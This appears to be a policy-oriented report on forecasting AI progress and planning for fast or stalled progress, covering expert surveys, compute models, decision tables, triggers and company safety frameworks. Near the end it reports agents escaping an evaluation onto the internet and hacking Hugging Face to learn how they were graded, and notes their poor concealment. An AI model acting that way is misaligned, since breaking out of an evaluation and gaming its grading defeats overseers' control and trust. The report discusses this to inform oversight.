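| Specific dates for AGI | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions move them a lot |
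| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | No agreement across disciplines about how fast AI will spread |

Both ends of this order make sense. Anyone can check how many chips companies bought, while models that predict a date for AGI depend on quantities such as the brain's computing power, for which estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

The high rating for moving dates is too generous because the forecasts are not independent evidence. Surveys, prediction markets and compute models have all shifted to earlier dates, but the people behind them read the same papers and react to the same new systems. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. Investment isn't independent evidence either, because the companies that spend the most also make many of the boldest predictions.

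### Direction, speed and confidence

People who predicted that machines would become more capable have been right over every period of several decades since the 1950s. This record is good support for the continuation claim, although a particular field can stall long enough to ruin a plan.

Forecasters have a poor record on the speed of AI progress, and their errors don't run in a consistent direction. The founders of AI were decades too early about broad goals, while forecasters since 2021 have often been years too late about specific tests. No standard correction, such as doubling or halving every predicted timeline, would therefore work. Brundage reported that short-term, quantitative and model-based forecasts tend to do better than long-term, verbal and intuitive ones. That is probably still true, but the quantitative forecast for the MATH benchmark was wrong by a factor of four despite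 looking less than a year ahead.

The most consistent fault is overconfidence. Minsky was "convinced", the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to something that happened within three years, and the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance to something that METR thinks happened within three months. People noticed these examples because the forecasts missed, and plenty of other events considered unlikely did not happen. Still, a planner who hears that some development in AI has a 3% chance should prepare as if it might be 10% or more.

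Selective memory makes past forecasts harder to judge. Simon's promise of machines that could do any work is much more famous than a 1972 survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie, in which most of the British and American computer scientists he asked expected human-level machines to take fifty years or more. People also forget sceptics' mistakes and dull forecasts that came true, such as Russell and Norvig's line on a chart. A ministry can avoid this in its own work by writing down every forecast it relies on, with its date and probability, before anyone knows which ones will be memorable.

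## Writing a forecast that states what it depends on

A clear forecast gives a date, a probability, and whether that probability depends on assumptions. "70% by 2035" could be unconditional, with the 70% already allowing for the ways its assumptions could fail, or conditional, with the 70% holding only while, say, companies keep paying for research and no government intervenes. If those assumptions have a 25% chance of failing, and failure would prevent the event, the conditional 70% becomes an unconditional probability of about 53% (0.75 × 0.7). People often repeat a conditional forecast without its condition, which introduces the premise of inevitable progress without an argument for it.

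### A survey that assumes no disruption

The most quoted survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), contains a condition of this kind. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They offered $50 for taking part and kept the invitation vague so that people with strong views would not be especially likely to reply. They received 2,778 responses, a 15% response rate.

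The main question concerned high-level machine intelligence, which exists when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Each respondent gave three dates, each with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The 50% date had been 2060 when the same question was asked fourteen months earlier, and had moved by only one year between 2016 and that survey.

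Respondents were told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so a delay caused by a long war or a collapse of research funding wouldn't make the 2047 forecast wrong. It isn't clear whether a ban on advanced AI would count as such a disruption, because a ban could leave the rest of science alone, and respondents may have read the phrase differently. They also estimated that halving any one of five inputs over the past decade, including funding and researchers' effort, would have substantially reduced progress.

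Grace and colleagues state the condition in their abstract, but the summary by Sarma and colleagues gives the 2047 date without it. A planner who reads only that summary would take 2047 as an unconditional forecast, although it assumes that nothing goes badly wrong.

A separate group of 774 respondents answered a question about jobs instead of tasks. They estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which the survey calls full automation of labour. The 50% date was 2116, down from 2164 in the previous survey. This question did not include the assumption about disruption. Sarma and colleagues say the date is later for jobs than for tasks because full automation also requires economic deployment, but respondents were told to "think feasibility, not adoption".

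The 69-year gap is strange, since a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains it. Respondents may have expected disruption when nobody told them to ignore it. They had also just considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them think more about physical work.

Smaller changes in wording mattered too. Half the respondents named the year by which they thought machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving, and their answers put that year 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers put the 50% point 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

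A survey forecast also depends on how the answers are combined. If three experts put the chance of an event by 2040 at 90%, 20% and 10%, their mean is 40% and their median is 20%. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* rates the effect of switching from means to medians as high, but rates confidence that the switch is an improvement as very low.

The 13-year shift is more informative than the date because both surveys used the same wording. But the later survey is three years old. Its respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and it took three. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reported in October 2025 that a 2024 survey had been completed and its results were "coming soon".

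The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent panel separates whether AGI will arrive from when, while the older survey combines them. The panel's median answers were an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does arrive, a date of 2050. Together, these imply a chance of roughly 40% by 2050. Quoting 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century.

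### What the models extrapolate

Compute-centric models estimate how much compute an ability would require, then estimate when developers will have that much. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, based its estimate of the requirement mainly on comparisons with the human brain. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the same foundation added a feedback loop in which AI takes over research tasks, which speeds up improvements in chips and algorithms. The AI Futures Project's model also includes such a loop.

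| Model | What it extrapolates | Does it allow for an interruption? |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Spending on training, computing power per dollar, efficiency of algorithms | Spending levels off near a ceiling, but there is no separate chance of a halt |
| Davidson, 2023 | The same inputs, plus research done by AI | No separate chance of a halt |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Effective compute, matched to time horizons, coding speed or revenue | No, it assumes development as fast as is technically feasible |
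| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI's skill at choosing experiments, staff productivity, the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | No, it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown |

The hardest part is often saying how much compute is enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to a fully automated programmer, or whether any finite one would. The AI Futures Project now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, by repeatedly doubling the amount above 1. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the amount above 1 is 0.5, and three doublings raise the speed to 2, 3 and then 5 times. This measure is easier to interpret than a time horizon, but it relies on companies knowing how much faster their staff have become.

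In November, Lifland and colleagues compared several ways to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. Extending the recent growth in AI's skill at choosing experiments gave July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's figures on automated tasks gave late 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate of the current speed-up, gave February 2027.

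The agreement between these methods is not evidence about interruptions, because they all leave out a deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause in the same post, so they hope for the slowdown that their forecast assumes won't happen. One of their methods, a simple model by Davidson, also assumes that AI software can keep improving itself at an accelerating rate without more hardware, which is disputed. If it can, the model predicts superintelligence in about a year.

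A conditional forecast is fine as long as its condition is always stated with it. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey that asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters what would follow under several hypothetical scenarios. Questions like these can show whether two people disagree about how likely an acceleration is or about what it would do. Sarma and colleagues recommend them because officials can't tell from a 20% probability alone whether anything they do would change it.

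### From a condition to a probability

A planner can turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one in six steps. For the ministry and its translators they might look like this:

1. Fix the capability and the date. "By the end of 2036, our reviewers will pass 95 of 100 randomly chosen machine translations of treaties unchanged."
2. Write down the conditions. Developers can still finance new systems, chips are available, and no government halts the work.
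3. Forecast the capability under those conditions.
4. Estimate how likely the conditions are to fail, and for how long.
5. Combine the two estimates.
6. Change each number and see whether the decision changes.

Suppose the ministry thinks that, if nothing interrupts development, machines have a 10% chance of reaching its standard in any given year. The chance that they haven't done so after ten years is 0.9^10, or 35%, which leaves a 65% chance that they have.

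Now suppose there is also a 5% chance each year of an interruption that lasts past 2036, perhaps 2% for a binding pause and about 3% for a war or a collapse in funding. These numbers are illustrative, but any planner who uses the forecast has to choose some, and leaving interruptions out assigns them a probability of zero.

Apply the interruption first each year. In 2027 there is a 95% chance of no interruption and then a 10% chance of success, so the chance of success that year is 9.5%. The chance that neither has happened by the end of the year is 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%. The second year therefore adds 0.855 × 9.5%, or 8.1%, the third adds 0.855 × 8.1%, and so on. The ten years add up to

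0.095 × (1 − 0.855^10) / (1 − 0.855) ≈ 52%.

There is a 27% chance that an interruption comes before success, and a 21% chance that neither happens by the end of 2036. Even with unlimited time, the chance of success would never pass 66%, because an interruption could still come first.

The table shows how the ten-year result changes with both numbers.

| Yearly chance of arrival | No interruption | 2% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year |
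|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 36% | 31% | 25% |
| 10% | 65% | 59% | 52% | 42% |
| 20% | 89% | 83% | 74% | 62% |

Suppose the ministry would close its translators' course only if the chance of success were above 60%. It would then close the course in every column if it put the yearly chance of arrival at 20%, and keep it open in every column at 5%. The risk of interruption changes the decision only in the middle row, so the ministry should probably work on the arrival estimate before it argues about treaties and stock markets.

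The length of an interruption matters as much as its likelihood. If development were certain to stall for three of the ten years and then resume at the old rate, the chance of success would also be 52% (1 − 0.9^7). But after twenty years it would be 83%, compared with 63% under a 5% yearly risk of a permanent halt. A university planning a building could therefore reasonably treat the same risk differently from a ministry planning next year's intake.

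This calculation treats the two risks as unrelated, but they probably aren't. Machines close to translating treaties would also be close to doing much other work, which might prompt governments to step in. A funding slump would also lower the chance of arrival well before it stopped progress. A planner can allow for this by raising the interruption risk in later years, or by making a separate forecast for scarce funding.

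It is also possible to count interruptions twice. Metaculus forecasters are predicting when AGI will arrive, so they should already have allowed for wars and bans. Subtracting another 5% a year from their forecast would be a mistake, but the AI Futures Project's November forecast does need the subtraction. Part of the gap between the two groups' dates may come from this rather than from disagreement about technology.

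The same arithmetic can test whether disruption explains the 69-year gap in the survey of AI researchers. A constant 2.8% yearly chance of arrival roughly reproduces their answers for machine intelligence, with 11% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Adding a 2.7% yearly chance of a permanent halt would move the 50% date to 2116, so a fairly small risk, compounded over decades, would be enough to explain the whole gap at 50%.

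But it would barely affect the early years. With that risk included, the chance by 2037 would still be about 28%, while respondents gave full automation of labour only a 10% chance by then. Expected disruption may explain part of the gap, but respondents must also have taken the two questions to be about different things.

### How far to trust a trend

Forecasts under stated conditions often extend a trend, and a trend needs a margin of error. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how large that margin should be, using the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer.

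The model treats the logarithm of a cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so if a factory fire makes chips 20% more expensive than expected this year, next year's improvement starts from that higher price. The more usual method fits a straight line through the data and assumes that prices will return to it, which makes long-range forecasts look more reliable than they are.

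If the forecaster knows the typical size of the shocks, the variance of the error is

*K*²(τ + τ²/*m*).

*K* is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, τ is the number of years ahead, and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The τ term in the brackets reflects how shocks accumulate over time. The τ²/*m* term is needed because a drift averaged from a few years is probably somewhat wrong, and the error is repeated in every year of the forecast.

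With *K* = 0.2 and six yearly changes, the variance after five years is 0.04 × (5 + 25/6), or 0.37. The standard deviation is 0.61 in natural logarithms, which is a factor of e^0.61, or about 1.8. After ten years the factor is about 2.8. If the trend predicts that a cost will fall to a tenth in ten years, the cost has roughly a two in three chance of ending up between a third and a thirtieth. A forecaster who also has to estimate *K* from the same six changes should widen the factors to about 2.2 and 3.8.

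Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also have larger shocks. A *K* of 0.2 is about typical for a cost that falls tenfold in a decade. AI developers' computing costs have recently fallen faster, with a dollar buying about 1.5 times as much computing each year as the year before. Farmer and Lafond's fitted line suggests a *K* of about 0.33 at that rate. The central forecast is then that a dollar will buy 58 times as much computing after ten years, with a one-standard-deviation range from about 11 to 310. The forecast could easily be four years early or late.

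They tested the method thousands of times by forecasting from a past date, using the five most recent changes before it, and comparing the forecast with what happened. The formula described the real errors well once they allowed for the tendency of a good year to follow a good year, which makes errors somewhat larger. The forecasts were useful even though several of the technologies went through abrupt changes of trend, which is good evidence against the view that technological trends can't be extrapolated at all. Expert opinion has sometimes done much worse. For decades, forecasts of what nuclear power would cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

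However, Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no clear improvement over the whole period, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. The margin of error therefore describes technologies that kept improving, and a forecaster at the start of the period could not have known which ones would. For AI, a forecaster can use the formula to estimate the ordinary uncertainty around a trend, but has to add separately the chance that the trend ends. The method also predicts costs, not what people will be able to do with cheaper computing.

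### Multiplying too many conditions

A forecaster can easily list too many conditions. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an essay for an Open Philanthropy competition, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied the probabilities of ten conditions. They defined transformative AGI as AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. Ted Sanders worked at OpenAI, so the low estimate was not an outsider's dismissal of the technology.

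| What has to happen by 2043 | Chance, given the steps above |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running one costs under $25 for an hour of human work | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots are built in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
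| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The competition's judges had put the chance at between about 10% and 45%.

The low total comes mostly from the technical steps in the first five rows, which multiply to about 1%. The last five rows, which cover disruptions such as wars and regulation, multiply to 38%. Over twenty years, that is equivalent to a risk of about 4.8% a year, almost the same as in the ministry's example.

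Multiplying ten probabilities nearly always produces a small one. Ten steps need to average 93% each for the product to reach 50%. A small result can be correct, because some events do require many unlikely things to happen. But the method goes wrong if the steps share a cause and the forecaster doesn't allow for it.

Suppose ten steps each seem to have a 60% chance of success. Multiplying those chances gives a 0.6% chance that all ten succeed. But suppose the 60% is an average over two equally likely possibilities. Either AI is easy and every step has a 90% chance, or it is hard and every step has a 30% chance. The chance that all ten succeed is then half of 0.9^10, plus almost nothing, or about 17%, which is nearly thirty times as high. To get 17% by multiplication, the forecaster would have to estimate each step's chance assuming the earlier steps had succeeded, which would raise the estimate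 to about 90% by the tenth step.

People find this hard to do. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about an even chance at each, and arrived at a 2% chance overall. Trump won the nomination. The popularity that got him through the early stages also helped him in the later ones, so the stages weren't independent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later called this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy.

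Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection. They say that their figures are conditional, and that they would have given the expansion of chip production a much lower chance if they hadn't assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded. They add that success can make later steps harder. A country that sees its rival invent AGI may be more likely to start a war, and voters who fear for their jobs may demand regulation. This is a good reply, since it means that links between steps don't always raise the total. But it doesn't show that they raised their other estimates by enough, which is difficult to check from outside.

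The other common objection is that a step may have an alternative. If either of two independent methods would do, and each has a 40% chance of working, the step has a 64% chance. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answer that they chose generic steps that don't depend on a particular algorithm. That is true of most of them, but less true of the requirement that AGIs learn faster than people. Every human surgeon has to be trained separately, whereas a machine that took ten years to learn surgery could be copied the next day. Slow learning would delay the first such machine but might not prevent wide use by 2043.

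The early steps look more likely now than they did in 2023. None of the steps is complete, because nobody has yet built AI that does nearly all valuable work. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the four sources of progress he identified in March 2025 (larger training runs, reinforcement learning, more thinking time and better software around the models) have all kept working. The 60% chance of finding the algorithms was based on promising progress and the fact that nobody knew how to do it. Progress has since been much faster than most forecasters expected, so 60% now looks low.

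Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that AGIs would need new ways to practise in simulation or in parallel, since many human skills take years of feedback to learn. Reinforcement learning now lets AI systems practise programming and mathematics this way, but it is much less clear that it will work for skills such as managing people, where feedback takes months.

The 16% for running costs relied on an estimate that the human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second. A hundred chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second reach only a thousandth of the lower figure, yet a cluster of that size can serve many users of a large language model at once. This suggests that useful abilities can require far less computation than the comparison with the brain implied. It doesn't refute Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, because they allowed for a requirement up to 10,000 times smaller than the brain's,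 and today's models still can't do most jobs.

If a reader gives these three steps 90%, 80% and 50% and leaves the rest alone, the total rises ninefold, from 0.4% to 3.7%. It stays low because transformative AGI also depends on robots, chip factories and avoiding five possible derailments. Anyone forecasting whether machines will do nearly all human work by 2043 has to consider all of these. The ministry doesn't have to, because translating a treaty requires no robots and no massive expansion of the world's chip production. Even a well-founded forecast of under 1% for transformative AGI would therefore be no reason to expect that its translators will keep their jobs.

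## Making policy plans that hold up if progress speeds up or stalls

The ministry forecast about a 52% chance that machines would be able to translate treaties to its standard by the end of 2036. Planners rarely need certainty. A premise only has to be probable enough to justify the action based on it, and how probable that is depends on how much harm would come from wrongly acting on the premise or wrongly ignoring it.

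### When a premise is probable enough

Suppose the ministry is choosing between three plans. It could plan only for fast progress, by closing its translators' course now and laying off staff. It could plan only for a stall, by training and hiring as before and buying no software. Or it could adapt, by halving the course, testing machine translations twice a year and keeping its contracts short.

This table gives invented losses in millions of euros. "Fast" means machines meet the ministry's standard by the end of 2036, and "stall" covers everything slower.

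| Plan | Loss if progress is fast | Loss if progress stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Staked on fast progress | 2 | 8 |
| Staked on a stall | 12 | 1 |
| Adaptive | 4 | 3 |

If *p* is the chance of fast progress, the plan for fast progress loses an average of 2*p* + 8(1 − *p*) million, or 8 − 6*p* million. The plan for a stall loses an average of 1 + 11*p* million, and the adaptive plan loses an average of 3 + *p* million. The adaptive plan therefore loses less on average than the stall plan when *p* is above 20%, and less than the fast plan when *p* is below about 71%. When *p* is 52%, the adaptive plan loses an average of 3.5 million, compared with 4.9 million for the fast plan and 6.7 million for the stall plan.

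The ministry can now replace the 60% threshold it had assumed for closing its course with 72%. It doesn't have to settle the argument about interruptions, because ignoring them only raises its forecast from 52% to 65%, and the adaptive plan is best at both figures. A planner who calls progress inevitable sets *p* at 100% and closes the course, which the ministry's forecast is too low to justify.

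The limits move when the losses change:

| Change to the table | Adaptive plan is best between |
|---|---|
| None | 20% and 71% |
| Being unprepared for fast progress costs 22, not 12 | 10% and 71% |
| Closing the course too early costs 15, not 8 | 20% and 86% |
| The adaptive plan costs 4 in a stall, not 3 | 27% and 67% |
| The adaptive plan costs 6 under fast progress, not 4 | 25% and 56% |

Closing the course too early might cost 15 million if the ministry disbanded a team that would take years to rebuild. In that case, the ministry should keep the course open even if fast progress is 80% likely. Decisions that are hard to reverse need much stronger evidence than decisions an official can undo next year.

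Planners who refuse to put a probability on fast progress can still compare each plan with the best one for each outcome. The adaptive plan is never more than 2 million worse than the best plan, whereas the fast plan can be 7 million worse and the stall plan 10 million. But a rough probability is usually better than none. Planners using only this method would choose the adaptive plan even if fast progress had a 1% chance, and at 1% that plan loses nearly three times as much on average as the stall plan.

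Doing a bit of everything doesn't make a plan adaptive. If the ministry halved its translator course but never tested machine translation, it would have fewer translators and still not know when to act.

### Three strategies and what they stake on speed

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based a national strategy on the expectation of fast AI progress. He extrapolated the growth of effective compute and called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", which he said required only "believing in straight lines on a graph". He expected AI to take over AI research soon afterwards and make a decade's worth of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He therefore urged American laboratories to protect their secrets from Chinese spies and urged the country to build enormous computing clusters. He expected the government to be running its own AGI project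 by 2027 or 2028.

His straight-line extrapolations have predicted AI capabilities better than most expert forecasts of the time. But the case for a government project also assumes that the project would keep the United States ahead, make the work safer and not push China into a race. The last assumption is the weakest, because talking about a race can help start one.

Aschenbrenner also recognised that his lines could not continue for long. He thought that spending could not keep multiplying much past 2030, so AGI might take far longer if it didn't arrive by then. His strategy would then leave behind a militarised industry and a worse relationship with China. Some of his advice is useful either way, since stolen models are a problem at any speed. (He now runs an investment fund based on the same expectations, so he has a financial interest in them.)

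Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also expected very capable AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), but opposed a Manhattan Project for building it. They argued that rivals would sabotage such a project instead of waiting to lose. They proposed using this threat as a deterrent, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction. Any state that sought AI dominance would expect others to disable its project by hacking it or even bombing its data centres. They also wanted to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and to make more chips at home.

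So two strategies that expect fast progress disagree about their most important decision. Someone who accepts the forecast still has to work out how rivals would respond to it.

Deterrence of this kind depends on knowing how close a rival is to building a dangerous system. The training run that will produce one may look like any other, which would make it harder to detect than a missile. A government that guesses wrongly might bomb a harmless data centre or act too late. Better algorithms are also easy to copy, so destroying a data centre might delay a rival by only a few months. Hendrycks has continued to defend the idea against critics, but detecting the danger in time remains a serious problem.

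In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead expected AI to change society about as much as electricity did, and over decades. Companies can build a capable model quickly, they argued, but turning it into reliable products takes longer, and organisations take longer still to change how they work. They recommended building resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever causes it, through measures such as better cyber defences and systems for reporting accidents. They opposed restricting AI to a few trusted companies, because a failure at one of those companies would then affect everybody.

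Slow adoption does not protect against a model that does harm while its developer is still testing it. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) conceded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that their earlier essay had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. They had also been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

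Kapoor and Narayanan kept most of their position. They argue that the agents' behaviour was discovered while it was still far from causing serious harm, partly because the agents were bad at hiding it. This is reassuring about those agents, but agents that hid their behaviour well would not appear among the known incidents. The policy of resilience has held up better than the argument for slow change. Kapoor and Narayanan now want urgent investment in cyber defence and in tools for controlling agents, which would be useful whether AI improves quickly or slowly.

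### How official bodies plan for different speeds

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* was written for governments by an international panel of scientists. According to the law firm Wiggin, it says AI progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically by 2030. An Australian government page, *International AI safety report 2026*, notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations.

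The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) describes four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It drew on expert advice and a trial set of capability indicators. In the slowest scenario, as the law firm Trowers summarises it, capabilities level off and today's reliability problems persist. The scenarios can all be plausible without being equally likely, so planners who want probabilities have to estimate them themselves.

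The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* makes a stronger assumption. Its first key finding is that "AI capabilities will continue to increase", even in scenarios with a significant slowdown. Contracts already signed make that assumption fairly safe for the next few years, but it would be a poor basis for a plan that runs to 2036.

Scenarios are most useful for finding where a plan fails. The ministry could replace the two columns in its table with the OECD's four and look for any column in which its preferred plan does very badly. It might discover that its translators could cope with a stall or an acceleration, but not with ten years of software that is nearly good enough and needs constant checking.

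Most scenarios vary the technology but leave out people's reactions. Jedlička argues that the expectation of advanced AI could disrupt society before the AI arrives. Suppose students hear that translation has no future and stop applying for the ministry's course. If progress then stalls, the ministry will run short of translators even though machines haven't replaced any. So a plan needs at least one scenario in which the public believes a forecast that turns out to be wrong.

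Sarma and colleagues at RAND compare AI planning with defence planning. Officers prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because the war is plausible and being unprepared for it would be terrible. For the same reason, Sarma and colleagues want governments to ask how to prepare for a range of futures instead of when AGI will arrive.

They also consider the common argument that governments should plan for early AGI because under-preparing does more harm than over-preparing. They object that this argument can justify almost any spending, as the ministry's table shows. If an official entered 1,000 instead of 12 as the loss from being unprepared, the adaptive plan would beat the stall plan whenever the chance of fast progress exceeded 0.2%. The choice would then depend on an invented number and hardly at all on the forecast. Over-preparing also does harm, for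 example through rules that only large companies can afford to follow, but people notice this harm less because nobody can count the inventions it prevented.

Their main practical advice is to match the timing of each policy to the evidence it needs. Security measures should respond to what AI can demonstrably do, before anyone sells it. Support for research should continue regardless of forecasts, because stopping and starting wastes money. Help for workers can wait until effects on jobs are visible, but governments need years to set up retraining schemes and unemployment insurance, so they have to build these beforehand.

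Planners can also use the conditional questions they recommend to decide what to do next. For example, the ministry could ask, "If we pay for a test collection of 1,000 treaties this year, how much sooner will we know which translators to retrain?" The answer would help it decide what to buy, whereas the answer to "When will machines translate treaties?" would only give it a date.

### Writing a trigger

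An adaptive plan works only if something makes people adapt. A trigger is an observable event, fixed in advance, that sets off a planned action or review. The ministry could write one like this:

| Part | The ministry's version |
|---|---|
| Indicator | How many of 100 randomly chosen machine translations of treaties the reviewers pass unchanged, tested every January and July |
| Threshold | At least 95 in two tests in a row |
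| Action | Close the translators' course to new students |
| Person responsible | The head of language services, who acts within 30 days or explains to the minister in writing why not |

Requiring two good results in a row guards against luck. Suppose only 90% of a system's translations deserve to pass. The system has about a 6% chance of scoring 95 or more in any one test. Over ten years of half-yearly tests, it would have about a 69% chance of doing so at least once, but only about a 6% chance of doing so twice in a row. If 98% of its translations deserved to pass, it would have a 97% chance of passing its first two tests. The second test would make the ministry wait an extra six months, but that would do little harm compared with wrongly closing a course.

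Most proposed triggers are set off only by fast progress, but a plan that must survive a stall also needs a trigger for slow progress. The ministry might restore its full intake of students if the average score rose by less than two points in two years. It should compare yearly averages, because a system whose true score is 80% can easily score 76% or 84% by chance.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who expect AGI to be far off should reconsider once AI can complete several-week software projects by itself. People could already disagree about whether this has happened, because the suggested trigger doesn't specify which projects count or how often the AI has to succeed. According to METR's June progress report (2026), agents can rebuild complex programs without seeing the source code, a task that would take people weeks. Yet METR's November time horizon for the best models was only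 about a working week.

The same RAND report warns against treating its indicators as "trip wires" that automatically trigger a response. AI passed professional exams and got top scores on tests that were supposed to stay difficult for years, but no single result changed policy much. People argued about what each result meant, and the right response depended on circumstances that nobody had foreseen.

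This is a good reason to have some triggers start a review instead of an action. The harder an action is to undo, the more reason there should be to review it first. The ministry can automatically close a course for one year and reopen it the next, but someone should have to look at the evidence again before it dismisses its translators.

### How triggers fail

Some triggers stop working because the test becomes too easy for new models. GPT-3 scored about 43% on the MMLU exam questions in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since then, many frontier models have scored in the high 80s. A trigger set to fire at every ten-point gain would have fired four times in three years and then stopped, although AI kept improving. METR has a similar problem with much harder tests, and Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of their November update.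 A planner can allow for this by adding a trigger that requires someone to commission a harder test when any system scores above 90% on the current one.

Other warnings come too late. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. He cited an early British commission that thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from unpaved roads.

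Collingridge's answer was to prefer choices that are easy to correct. For the ministry, this means storing its translations in a format that any supplier's software can read, and keeping enough translators to check the work. Adrian Smith and Andy Stirling similarly want societies to support a wider range of technological paths, and they argue that determinism is convenient for those who already control the choices. The University of Sussex's *Sussex academics challenge tech‑driven futures in a UNESCO think‑piece* (2026) summarises their UNESCO essay. Keeping several paths open costs more than choosing one, but choosing the adaptive plan means accepting this kind of cost if progress stalls.

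A planner can also calculate how early a warning has to come. If an ability doubles every *d* months and the response takes *L* months, the threshold for acting should be the dangerous level divided by 2^(*L*/*d*). Suppose officials are worried about systems that can do 400-hour tasks, and they need a year to respond. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, they have to act at about 40 hours. If they check only every six months, they could respond up to six months later, so the threshold falls to 12.5 hours. At the older doubling time of seven months, the same delays would allow a threshold of about 67 hours. Many policies take longer than a year, so at the current pace some of them have to begin before there is anything alarming to measure.

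Even a timely warning is useless if nobody acts on it. AI companies' safety frameworks are the best test of this, because they promise particular safeguards when a model reaches particular abilities. In August 2026 OpenAI's upcoming Astra model crossed the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI said on 7 August that it had paused parts of the model's development, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). So crossing the threshold did lead to action, but the action was limited. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #181* that Astra was still on track for wide release, and a version was in use by November.

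OpenAI announced a broader slowdown on 18 August while it overhauled its research and training systems. X-Risk Daily reported that the slowdown was prompted by the attack on Hugging Face, which had surprised the company the month before. Anthropic also slowed some of its training to improve safety, according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). These decisions count against the view that companies never slow down under competition. But a framework is supposed to prompt action before an accident, and OpenAI announced this slowdown after one.

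Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause even if its competitors did not. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further changes to its thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Some revision is sensible, because early thresholds were vague. But a threshold gives outsiders little assurance if the company can change it when a model is about to reach it.

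Anthropic's threshold for automated research also shows how hard it can be to tell whether a trigger has fired. The company said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had by 15 July had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, saying that by the autumn the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

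Nobody can measure such a factor precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Planners should therefore decide in advance what to do when the estimate is too close to the threshold to tell whether it has been crossed. If the threshold is meant to give early warning, they should treat it as crossed when that is plausible, because waiting for proof would make the warning late.

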